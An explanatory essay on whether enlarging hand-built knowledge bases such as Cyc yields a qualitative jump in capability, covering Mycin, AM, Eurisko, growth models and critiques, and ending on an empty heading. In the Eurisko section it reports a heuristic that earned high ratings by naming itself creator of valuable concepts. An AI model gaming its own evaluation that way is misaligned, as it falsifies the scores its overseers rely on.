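# Whether enlarging hand-built knowledge bases produces a qualitative change in capability

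## What a hand-built knowledge base is, and what would count as a qualitative change

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a form a program can reason with. From the 1960s on, researchers in artificial intelligence filled such stores by hand. They questioned specialists, studied textbooks and typed in what they found, one statement at a time. Most of the results were expert systems, programs that do a specialist's task, such as choosing an antibiotic or completing a computer order, by applying rules specialists supplied. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a much larger effort to write down common sense.

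Few people doubted that more knowledge made these programs more useful, but they disagreed about whether enough of it would make the programs different in kind. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) predicted that once a knowledge base passed a certain size, the machine would cope with the unexpected and begin to learn for itself. To judge this prediction, we need to define some terms and decide what data would show a difference in kind.

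### The parts of a knowledge-based system

Every program contains some knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program, which contains a lot of tax law. Its programmers coded that law for one use only, so using it to give tax advice would mean recoding it. A knowledge base holds such content as separate, explicit statements that can serve more than one purpose. A program called an inference engine draws conclusions from them.

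*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes this division in Mycin, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Mycin stored its medical statements separately from the procedure for applying them, so its builders could change the statements without rewriting the procedure. Most of the statements were rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this". *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the same book, shows a user entering the rule that if an organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The user rated the certainty of that conclusion at 9 out of 10, and Mycin stored it as 0.9. Each statement in a knowledge base, whether a single fact or a general rule, is called an assertion.

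An inference engine can run rules in either direction. Suppose a knowledge base holds these:

1. If a thing is an oak, it is a tree.
2. If a thing is a tree, it is a plant.
3. If a thing is a plant, it will die one day.

Forward chaining goes from facts to conclusions. Someone enters the fact that the thing in the garden is an oak. The engine finds a rule whose condition this fact satisfies, rule 1, and adds "it is a tree" to the store. That new fact satisfies rule 2, which adds "it is a plant", and rule 3 then adds "it will die one day". The engine stops when no rule yields anything new. It does all this without being asked a question, and with thousands of rules it would also derive many facts nobody wanted.

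Backward chaining starts with a question and works back to the facts that would settle it. For example, to determine whether the thing in the garden will die, the engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 3, which requires the thing to be a plant. Rule 2 would establish that it is a plant if it were a tree, and rule 1 would establish that it is a tree if it were an oak. No rule concludes that anything is an oak, so the engine prompts the user to say whether the thing is one. A yes establishes that the thing will die, but a no leaves the question open, because failing to find a proof that it will die is no evidence that it won't.

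Mycin worked mostly backward, so a consultation was a series of questions to the physician. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' orders into complete computer configurations, worked forward from the order. As Lenat and Feigenbaum stress, both engines were simple, and the programs' power came from what people had put into the rules.

Knowledge can be written as frames as well as rules. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed the frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. In practice, a frame is a record that describes one concept by named properties, or slots. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, give the example of irrigating, which is a kind of transporting: the thing transported is water, the recipients are plants, and it helps them in growing. Teaching has slots of the same names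 with different contents (the recipients are students, and it helps them in learning), so a program can begin to draw an analogy by matching the slots.

Frames were awkward for many ordinary statements, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio," which relates three things, and "every married person married someone," which is about no particular couple. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that his team moved to a more expressive language based on formal logic because of cases like these. This is why Cyc's early plans give its size in frames and its later reports give it in assertions.

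Whatever their format, a knowledge base's statements are written using an ontology, a system of categories and relations that limits what they can be about. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, described Mycin's ontology. It included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were not properly part of it, because Mycin collected many facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient with another.

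### Brittleness and the acquisition bottleneck

When McCarthy entered a case of cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. A physician would know to treat the diarrhea as well, but Mycin's output includes no warning that the advice is incomplete. McCarthy calls such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually give no sign that they have reached its limits.

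Lenat and Feigenbaum made the same point with an invented case. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, might diagnose measles. The program prompts for age, spots and their color, and each answer satisfies a condition. No condition requires the patient to be alive, because the builders never considered a patient that wasn't. They could add a rule that cars do not catch measles, but the program would still misdiagnose a rusty bucket. A rule that only living things get diseases would cover both, provided the ontology distinguished living things from machines.

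People know many general statements of that kind. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a steep edge, and a person's to a broader plateau with a gentler slope. They attribute the difference to the layers of weaker, more general knowledge that people can fall back on. Mycin had no such layers. Bobrow and colleagues point out that it associated symptoms with diseases but contained no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

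The obvious remedy is to add more knowledge, but builders who tried this ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slowness and expense of getting knowledge out of people and into a program. *Knowledge Engineering* traces the first encounter to Dendral, a Stanford program of the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. An early version stored the atomic weight of carbon inside a piece of program code, which someone had to rewrite whenever a new element came up. Moving such facts into tables solved that problem. Communication between the engineer and the expert was harder to fix, because the engineer who wrote the rules did not know the field and the expert was not used to explaining how he reached a judgment. With Mycin, they worked in a repeating cycle in which the expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, the two discussed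 whatever had broken, and the expert tried new cases until something else went wrong. The builders had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules first, and sometimes needed to understand how the engine would use the new one.

Bennett and Engelmore report in *Experience Using EMYCIN* how long it took to write rules for two programs. SACON, which advised engineers on the use of structural-analysis software, took about four hours for each of its first 170 rules and about two hours for each one after that. CLOT, which dealt with bleeding disorders, took about an hour a rule, but a third-year student supplied its medical knowledge and no senior physician had yet refined it. At two hours a rule, a million rules would take two million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. This is only a rough guide, because specialist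 rules may well take longer to write than everyday truths, but it shows why a knowledge base that could take over the work of adding to itself was so attractive.

### Three meanings of "qualitative change"

Lenat and Feigenbaum's prediction has three parts: a sudden improvement in performance on one task, an ability to handle tasks the system wasn't built for, and growth that no longer depends on people. Each part needs separate evidence, because any of them could happen without the others. For example, a program might abruptly get better at diagnosing skin disease but still diagnose measles when given a description of a car.

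A researcher can look for a bend in the curve by keeping the task, test cases and inference engine fixed, adding knowledge in steps, and plotting the score after each step. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected each added piece of knowledge to raise the score more than the last until the program reached ordinary competence, and less after that. This would produce a curve that starts shallow, steepens and then flattens. A straight line, or a curve that flattens from the start, would count against their prediction, because each addition would raise the score by no more than the one before.

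Builders tend to enter the most useful rules first, which flattens the later part of a curve plotting capability against size, whatever the underlying relationship. The order of entry therefore has to vary between runs. The scoring method can also create a bend in the curve. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps and counts as done only if all ten are right. A program that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 11 percent of tasks; at 90 percent it completes 35 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. The score rises sharply even though accuracy on each step improves gradually. A bend is convincing only if it also appears when the scoring gives partial credit.

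Testing whether a system can cope outside its task requires cases that its builders did not foresee, and the knowledge base must contain nothing specific to those cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum give a good example, in which someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A person sees at once that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical factory scheduling program describes the machine at one level of detail and cannot work out what the hole changes.

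The cleanest experiment compares two programs with identical task rules, only one of which also has a large body of general knowledge. If breadth works as predicted, the second program scores higher on unforeseen cases, its lead widens as the general knowledge grows, and its remaining failures become milder, with crude but sensible answers replacing absurd ones. If breadth does not work, scores in a new area stay very low until people enter knowledge about that area, and then rise only there. Each new application then requires about as much hand entry as the one before, however large the base has become. The test is hard to apply to a knowledge base meant to cover everything, because outsiders can seldom tell which cases its builders had already provided for.

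For self-sustaining growth the thing to plot is the rate at which the base gains correct statements, split by where they came from. Let *h* be the number that staff enter in a year. With hand entry alone the base grows along a straight line. Now suppose the program also adds statements by reading or discovery, and adds more the more it already holds, say *g* a year for each statement in the base. With *K* statements in place, yearly growth is

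*h* + *gK*

and the machine's share overtakes the staff's when *K* passes *h*/*g*. This is the crossover point in its simplest form. With 100,000 hand entries a year and a *g* of 0.05 (figures chosen only for illustration), it comes at two million statements, and from there the curve bends upward even if the staff never grows.

The evidence for a crossover would be that the machine contributes a larger share of new statements as the base grows, at steady accuracy, while the human hours spent on each accepted statement fall toward zero. Without a crossover, growth depends on paid staff and stops when they stop working. Two intermediate results are easy to mistake for a crossover. If people have to approve every candidate statement, their working hours cap the machine's contribution, so the base grows faster but still linearly. Hand entry may also get faster as the base grows because, as Lenat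 and colleagues argued, copying and editing a similar entry is often quicker than writing a new one, but each entry still needs a person.

### Why a count of assertions misleads

All of these tests compare a program with itself at different sizes, and size is usually counted in assertions, which are a bad unit. Lenat called the precise number of assertions "a red herring" and used Cyc's roughly one thousand occupations to show why. Writing out, pair by pair, that people in one occupation are seldom in another (surgeons are rarely masons, doctors are rarely plumbers) takes up to a million rules. To record the same information, Cyc used about a thousand statements placing each occupation under a broader one, such as "surgeons are doctors", and a single general rule that two occupations are likely to be independent unless one is a kind of the other.

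Cyc's classification of living things saves even more statements. It combines 10,000 statements that place groups of organisms in the Linnaean system with one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. Given those 10,000 statements, the rule replaces some 50 million others of the form "no mouse is a moose".

A team could therefore multiply its count a thousandfold without adding any knowledge, and a good week's work might lower it. Stored conclusions also distort the count. By 1995, Cyc held about a million hand-written assertions and millions more that its own engine had inferred from them and kept for reuse. The inferred assertions can save time, but the hand-written ones already implied them, so counting them as growth would make a knowledge base look as if it could grow on its own. Hours of skilled entry are a better measure of size where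 anyone recorded them. Otherwise, a count is most informative when it separates general rules from single facts, and hand-written statements from derived ones.

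## The prediction that enough knowledge would cross a threshold

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that a knowledge base of under a million frames would bring a significant jump in performance, because at that size a program could generalize and draw analogies across the whole range of everyday knowledge. At around the same point, they planned to stop relying on hand entry and have the program acquire knowledge by reading.

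They presented the argument at a conference in Milan and followed it with a longer version in 1991. It has four steps: specific knowledge makes a program competent at one task, broad knowledge lets it cope with situations nobody planned for, existing methods of reasoning are good enough to use that knowledge, and learning speeds up as knowledge accumulates.

### How performance rises with knowledge

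The argument starts from the knowledge principle, which states that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, such as facts, methods, models and rules of thumb about its field. When work on Dendral began in the 1960s, most researchers thought a program's power lay in its inference engine. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that a program can often search for an answer it doesn't know, but keeping an answer takes far less work than searching for it. Much of what people know is therefore the saved result of someone else's search, as when they learn about electricity without doing the original experiments.

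Suppose a problem takes ten choices in a row, with eight options at each, which gives just over a billion possible sequences. A rule that eliminates half the options at every step leaves about a million. A second rule that halves the remaining options leaves 1,024, and a third leaves one. Doubling the computer's speed halves the search time, while each rule divides it by 1,024. If the computer has time to check ten thousand sequences, the first rule makes no visible difference, the second lets the computer solve the problem, and the third only saves time.

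Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of this general shape and marked three thresholds on it. The well-formedness threshold is the minimum knowledge a program needs to state the problem. Returns rise from there to the competence threshold, where the program performs like a typical practitioner. Further knowledge mostly covers rare cases, so it helps less often. At the total expert threshold, the program can handle almost all the rare cases, and more knowledge of the field helps even less.

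They estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to become competent with 50 to 1,000 rules, and that as many again would cover much of the remaining distance to total expertise. As evidence for the principle, they cited the spread of expert systems and one problem on which successive bodies of chemical knowledge had cut Dendral's candidate structures from nearly 43 million to one. These examples are good evidence that knowledge can replace search, but weaker evidence for the curve, which is a sketch. They did not plot any program's score as its rules accumulated, and a steep rise over the first few hundred rules of a narrow task is little evidence of what a million frames would do across all tasks.

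### Breadth and the sufficiency of known methods

The breadth hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing analogies to specific knowledge from distant fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of an engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar kind. She can use general electronics and her experience of the same company's other products. If those fail, she can think of the circuit as plumbing and look for leaks. She can also treat it like any other machine and switch it off and on, shake it or smack it, or she might draw on her memory of the last time her car broke down. These approaches are less reliable than knowing the circuit, but better than having nothing to try.

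They explained the success of analogy by the way causes are distributed in the world. If two situations share some unexplained similarities, a common cause may have produced them, so looking for more similarities is worthwhile. The search would seldom succeed if every event had its own kind of cause, and it would add little if there were only two or three kinds. They also argued that knowledge from a closely related subject isn't always the knowledge that helps. They wanted such a large knowledge base because a builder can't pick out a small relevant portion in advance if useful analogies can come from anywhere.

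Lenat and Feigenbaum drew much of their evidence from language. In "the box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, and in "the ink is in the pen", it is something to write with. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell the two meanings apart. Researchers could supply the facts needed for any one page of text, but the next page would need more. Expert systems had a similar problem. Each one simplified time, belief and physical objects in its own way, so connecting hundreds of them would take nearly all of common knowledge. These examples show that narrow programs lack broad knowledge, but not that adding it would fix them. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less hard evidence for this prediction than for the knowledge principle, and that otherwise they would have called it a principle too.

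A large knowledge base is of little use to a program that can't reason with it. In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behavior doesn't require a sophisticated control method that researchers had yet to invent. They thought the field already understood deduction, induction, analogy and generalization well enough for knowledge to be the bottleneck. In their view, strategies for choosing among these methods were also knowledge that people could write into the base. A simple program could then select a strategy, apply it for a while, check its progress and switch if another piece of knowledge recommended it.

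The rest of the prediction depends heavily on this hypothesis. If it is true, builders only have to keep adding knowledge, but if it is false, a knowledge base of any size could go unused because the program couldn't find the right item when it was needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew about this retrieval problem and deliberately postponed it. They proposed to wait until the program was finding distant analogies through long searches, then study what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and add that knowledge to the base.

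### AM, Eurisko and why they stopped

Lenat's belief in breadth came from two programs he had designed to learn by discovery. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) had proposed such learning as a long-range solution to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. But by 1987 he thought people would have to supply most of the knowledge before discovery could work.

The earlier program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. His *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that proposed small tasks and gave reasons for each. AM kept the tasks in order of priority. A typical task was to generalize a concept that had proved useful. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and reached numbers and arithmetic. One heuristic was to study the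 inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that his heuristics, which he had written for sets, did not suit the number theory AM had moved into. He added new ones, and the share rose slightly.

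Eurisko, AM's successor, treated heuristics as concepts, so it could modify them as AM had modified mathematical ones. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and let it run some 10,000 simulated battles. It settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, while a typical opponent had about twenty agile ones. It won the 1981 tournament, and won again the next year after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat credited the win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program, because he had read its results each morning, encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. One of those mistakes was a new heuristic that gained a high rating by finding the most valuable concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

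Lenat at first blamed AM's limits on its inability to invent heuristics for the new fields it reached. When he tried to make a program invent them, he came to think the way AM stored its concepts had mattered more. *EURISKO* explains that AM worked by altering short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For example, Lisp code can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and that the rest of the lists are equal. Without the comparison of first items, the same code tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Small edits to mathematical code often produced good mathematics, but similar edits to a heuristic almost always produced a useless one. Lenat therefore designed a new language for Eurisko in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense.

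Other researchers had trouble checking any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected that although the program performed impressively, its techniques were obscure, which made it a poor base for further research. Lenat had not published the code, and some of the published heuristics were vague. One rated a kind of conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", with no frequency specified. Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They admitted that the code should have been available, but held that the real lesson was about representation. They also acknowledged that the routines behind phrases like "similar to" and "not often" contained considerable mathematical knowledge. Some of AM's ability therefore came from unpublished code rather than from the heuristics Lenat had listed.

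The 1987 paper introduced a third explanation. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that Eurisko was ultimately limited by its lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", rather than by computer time or representation. By consensus reality they meant what everyone knows and assumes everyone else knows. They compared the two programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze.

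In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three explanations. He suspected that AM's basic operations for creating concepts produced so much interesting mathematics that trying them all would have worked nearly as well as following heuristics. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already used such operations to rediscover addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force. If Dietterich was right, AM had succeeded without any knowledge of the everyday world, and its success was a poor guide to what such knowledge could add.

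Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found another possible reason for the stall while rebuilding parts of both programs. AM had moved from lists to numbers using a heuristic that chose a standard representative for all lists of the same length. The heuristic could not use its own result as a starting point, so it worked only once. Haase argued that discovery continues only if a program can build on the concepts it creates. On his account, common-sense knowledge would not have restarted AM, because the obstacle was in how the heuristic worked.

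AM may have had both problems. One test would have been to give Eurisko a large body of general knowledge, without changing its methods, and see whether it ran for longer. No such body of knowledge existed, and Lenat set out to build one.

### Learning rate against amount known

Lenat and Feigenbaum summarized the plan in a graph of how fast a system can learn against how much it already knows. The graph has three curves, one for each way of adding knowledge.

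The curve for hand entry is nearly flat. It might slope down a little, because finding related concepts takes longer in a larger base, or up a little, because there is more to copy and edit. The curve for discovery starts very low and keeps getting steeper. The curve for reading and conversation also starts low, but it rises above hand entry once the system understands language well enough, since being told something is quicker than rediscovering it. Hand entry and reading both drop to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, which the authors marked F. Beyond F, nobody can tell the machine anything new, so it can learn only by discovery.

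They placed every program yet written, including AM and Eurisko, so far to the left that the learning curve was almost horizontal there. On this reading, AM's failure was no evidence against machine learning, because AM was too small for it. The same reasoning could excuse any system that failed before reaching the crossing, so the prediction can be tested only if they specify in advance where the crossing lies. They did not know whether discovery might briefly outpace reading near the point where the curves meet, or whether discovery would speed up or slow down past F.

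Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, explained why the curves should rise. Most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, so one that knows more has more places to attach something new. He saw two ways for a machine to acquire enough knowledge. One was to give it a newborn's instincts and senses and raise it in the real world for years. The other, which he chose for Cyc, was to write down what everyone knows and so "prime the pump".

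The original Cyc plan describes how existing knowledge might produce more. Lenat and colleagues imagined a knowledge base that already treats medicine as a kind of warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within but no medical counterpart, the program could suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself, leaving much less for a person to write. The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the base does, since a million entries form about half a trillion pairs, but most pairs are useless. Whether learning accelerates depends on how many comparisons are useful and how easily the program can find them.

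### A worked model of the crossover

The earlier formula for yearly growth, *h* + *gK*, also gives a date for the crossover. Lenat and Feigenbaum planned for about a million frames in ten years, so let *h*, the hand entry, be 100,000 frames a year. Let *g* be 0.1, which means the machine adds a tenth of the base's size every year. That second figure is invented, and the results are an illustration rather than an estimate. A base that starts empty has, after *t* years,

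*K* = (*h*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

frames. The crossover, at *h*/*g*, is now one million frames, and the base gets there after (ln 2)/*g* years, which is just under seven. The staff's rate *h* has dropped out of that date. A team twice as large would reach the crossover with a base twice as big, but no sooner. The date depends only on how well the machine turns knowledge into more knowledge.

The model also shows that a crossover doesn't require any sudden change in the machine. At a million frames, the machine adds exactly twice as many a year as it did at half a million. The crossover is the point where its output passes that of a particular staff. A threshold in the machine's own ability would require its contribution to rise more than proportionally with its size, at least over some range.

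Now suppose the machine's contribution levels off, perhaps because most of what it reads repeats what it has. Replace *gK* with

*mK*/(*K* + *s*)

where *m* is the most the machine can ever add in a year and *s* is the size at which it adds half of that. Setting *s* to 10*m* keeps its early growth about the same as before. The crossover then comes at *hs*/(*m* − *h*), and only if *m* is larger than *h*. The table gives the size of the base in millions of frames.

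| Machine's contribution | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Never |
| Rises without limit | 0.65 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 19.1 | 1.0 million frames, year 7 |
| Levels off at 300,000 a year | 0.63 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 1.5 million frames, year 10 |
| Levels off at 80,000 a year | 0.60 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | Never |

With the higher ceiling, the machine still overtakes the staff, but total growth can never exceed 400,000 frames a year. With the lower one, it never overtakes them, however large the base gets. After five years, the three bases with a machine contribution differ by only about 50,000 frames, so a team could hardly tell from its totals whether it was heading for runaway growth or would always depend on paid staff. It would have to track the machine's yearly additions and see whether they kept pace with the size of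 the base.

### The million frames and the authors' confidence

Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the figure of about a million with three estimates of how many concepts full breadth requires:

- The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000.
- Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages. Five languages would make a million.
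- Marvin Minsky assumed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours the authors allowed for the first 21 years, that comes to 800,000.

They described the estimates as independent, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each estimate multiplies a fairly solid count by a guess that could easily be off by a factor of several. The estimates also count different things, since a memory of one afternoon is not the same kind of item as a dictionary entry. The authors set aside two other methods that gave much larger numbers, counting the brain's neurons and synapses and counting the pixels in mental images, because it was unclear how the brain stores memories or whether mental images are what they seem.

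Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that a program would need only 20 to 50 percent of the million, because a listener who keeps failing to recognize ordinary concepts is too ignorant to talk to. If useful analogies are spread evenly among concepts, a system would need about 30 percent of all concepts to have a 30 percent chance of knowing the one behind a given analogy. They said they had no data on whether analogies are spread this way.

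They estimated that building the base would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and one decade. That is $50 and, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, 24 minutes of labor per frame. SACON's later rules had taken about two hours each, and a frame can contain several statements. The budget therefore depended on common sense being much quicker to write down than specialist knowledge, or on copying and editing saving a great deal of time.

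In 1989, Lenat also stated the target in different units, as tens of millions of facts and other items rather than a million frames. Cyc then had about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many, or roughly fifty million, by the end of 1994, about when he expected the crossover. A frame can contain many entries, so the two targets may be consistent, but without a fixed conversion between frames and entries, it is hard to say what size of knowledge base would have refuted the prediction.

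Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed "overwhelming evidence" for the knowledge principle and for their research method of building large programs and learning from the surprises, and strong evidence for the breadth hypothesis. They claimed only a moderate basis for the three-stage program of hand entry, reading and discovery, and only suggestive evidence for finishing it by the end of the century. They were most confident about the competence of narrow systems, which expert systems had already demonstrated, and least confident about the machine taking over its own education.

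They wrote that they were betting their professional lives on these hypotheses and that this scared them. Lenat thought the bet was worth making even at long odds. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", and saying that anyone who gets one should take it.

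## Arguments for and against a threshold

Some critics of Lenat's bet thought he was following classical AI into a dead end, according to the profile *Doug Lenat*. Others were indignant that anyone would take on the field's central problems before working out the theory. Arguments for the bet also varied, and some of them support building a large knowledge base without giving any reason to expect a threshold.

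### How knowledge combines

Programs can combine statements, so what a program can work out may grow faster than what people enter. In *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, Lenat (2017) described asking Google how tall the president was when Donald Trump was born. None of the results he checked had the answer, so he looked up who was president on Trump's date of birth (Harry Truman) and then how tall Truman was. A program that can link those facts doesn't need anyone to store the answer. Lenat wrote that Google could answer 70 billion questions with its 70 billion facts, while Cyc could answer "trillions of trillions of trillions" with 15 million assertions, because it could reason a few steps deep.

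A trillion trillion trillion is 10³⁶, which is close to the number of ways to pick five assertions in order from 15 million (7.6 × 10³⁵). Most of those picks are useless, since Truman's height and the fact that oaks are trees imply nothing together. A better estimate would count only assertions that connect. If each of *n* assertions connects to *b* others, the number of five-assertion chains is

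*n* × *b*⁴

If 15 million assertions each connect to ten others, they form 150 billion chains of four connections. If the number of assertions doubles and each still has ten connections, the number of chains only doubles. If the connections per assertion double as well, it rises 32-fold. The argument for a threshold therefore depends on each assertion gaining connections as the base grows. Lenat had some reason to expect this, because Cyc consisted largely of general rules. One of his examples, that someone who owns a thing owns all its parts, connects to every ownable object added later, whereas a fact about one city's mayor connects to very little.

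Even a 32-fold increase doesn't amount to a threshold, because each doubling has the same effect at any size. A bend in the curve is more likely if questions need several pieces of knowledge at once. If a base holds a fraction *p* of everyday knowledge, it can answer *p*⁵ of the questions that need five unrelated pieces of it. That is 3 percent when the base holds half of it, 33 percent at four-fifths and 59 percent at nine-tenths. Most of the improvement would come well after the 20 to 50 percent that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought would be enough, unless the program could substitute more general knowledge for a missing piece, as it could under the breadth hypothesis.

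Errors also combine when a system chains assertions together. Lenat (1995) stressed that everyday assertions are true only by default, and that some are wrong in settings such as heart surgery. If each assertion holds 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all five assertions in a chain hold only 77 percent of the time.

Marvin Minsky supported Cyc and shared Lenat's view that machines need a great deal of everyday knowledge. But in *Logical vs. Analogical* he warned that a rule that seems general within a small domain meets more and more exceptions as the domain widens. Suppose any two rules have a one-in-a-million chance of conflicting. Ten thousand rules would produce about 50 conflicts, and a million rules about 500,000. That is a hundred times as many conflicts per rule, and someone has to resolve them. Cyc reduced the number of conflicts by marking each assertion as true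 only in certain contexts, so that two rules conflict only if they apply in the same one. But people then have to decide where each rule applies.

### Content and architecture

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, including an exchange about Cyc. Yudkowsky had written that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then started wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who thought so highly of Eurisko should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Hanson understood that lesson to be that architecture is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

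People learn more easily about subjects they already know well. A cardiologist learns more from an hour with a new paper on heart valves than a lawyer does, presumably because she already knows so much about hearts. Applying this to machines assumes that a program with the same knowledge could use it the same way.

Yudkowsky denied that entering statements gives a program knowledge. He argued that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain has much the same large-scale structure as a person's. Cyc's architecture, he added, is far cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. Hanson answered that computers already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He thought researchers should pursue whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger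 ones, which might or might not be answering encyclopedia questions.

Hanson was right that chimpanzees are a poor guide to what computers can do. But if computers are that different from animals, the way people learn is also a poor guide, which makes the analogy with the cardiologist much weaker.

Hanson also suggested a test of whether content mattered as much as Lenat thought. If it did, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, since no other source came close to its size, scope and integration. He expected programs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary writing. Large language models later got their knowledge from ordinary writing, so content may have mattered as much as Hanson thought, even though later systems didn't need Cyc to supply it.

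His view of content did not lead him to expect a sudden change. He argued that if architecture matters little, an AI is less likely to race ahead by redesigning itself. He also thought Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason for optimism about human-level AI soon. Earlier in the debate, he had pointed out that most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. If common sense accumulates the same way, a program's ability could rise steadily without a threshold.

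### Adding new kinds of knowledge

John McCarthy agreed with Lenat and Feigenbaum that programs need common sense. He had persuaded the organizer of a workshop on the foundations of AI to invite their paper, and in a June 1987 letter to them he called it a substantial contribution. He added that researchers had always accepted the need for specialist knowledge, so Lenat and Feigenbaum must mean to claim something stronger. His main doubts were about how a program would represent all this knowledge.

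McCarthy used Mycin as his test case. It had no representation of events in time or of the fact that bacteria are organisms. He asked whether someone could add this knowledge as rules or would have to rewrite Mycin with a new ontology. If Mycin needed rewriting, he asked, would newer expert systems need it too, and would everything need rewriting every five years? He guessed that Mycin needed a new foundation but that its builders could keep its rules more or less intact. The fact that bacteria are small organisms that reproduce seemed to him quite different from a link between a symptom and a diagnosis, and he doubted that builders could always add new kinds of knowledge without changing the basic formalism.

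A knowledge base may grow in stages rather than smoothly, stopping when its builders reach something the format can't express and resuming once they redesign the format. A program that learns by reading would have the same problem, because it could store only what its format allowed.

McCarthy's other example was a system with one frame for horses, another for children's birthday parties, and nothing connecting them. If someone suggests bringing a horse to give the children rides, the planner has to consider whether the horse suits children of that age, whether the birthday boy gets a special role, what the others do while they wait, and how to handle the frightened ones. Neither frame contains the answers. McCarthy thought combining the frames clearly required logic or something equivalent, and he found nothing about this in the paper. Lenat and Feigenbaum relied heavily on analogy for new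 situations, and McCarthy asked them to say when and why it works better than generalization.

Lenat's team later accepted much of this in practice by moving Cyc from frames to a language based on logic. Ramanathan Guha, who helped develop that language, wrote with Lenat in 1993 that the team changed Cyc's language or code whenever it couldn't readily handle an assertion. Hanson quotes the passage in his defense of Cyc. This practice resolves McCarthy's worry about whether a large knowledge base can survive a change of format, but it also means that Cyc's growth depended on people who could redesign the format.

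### Meaning and context

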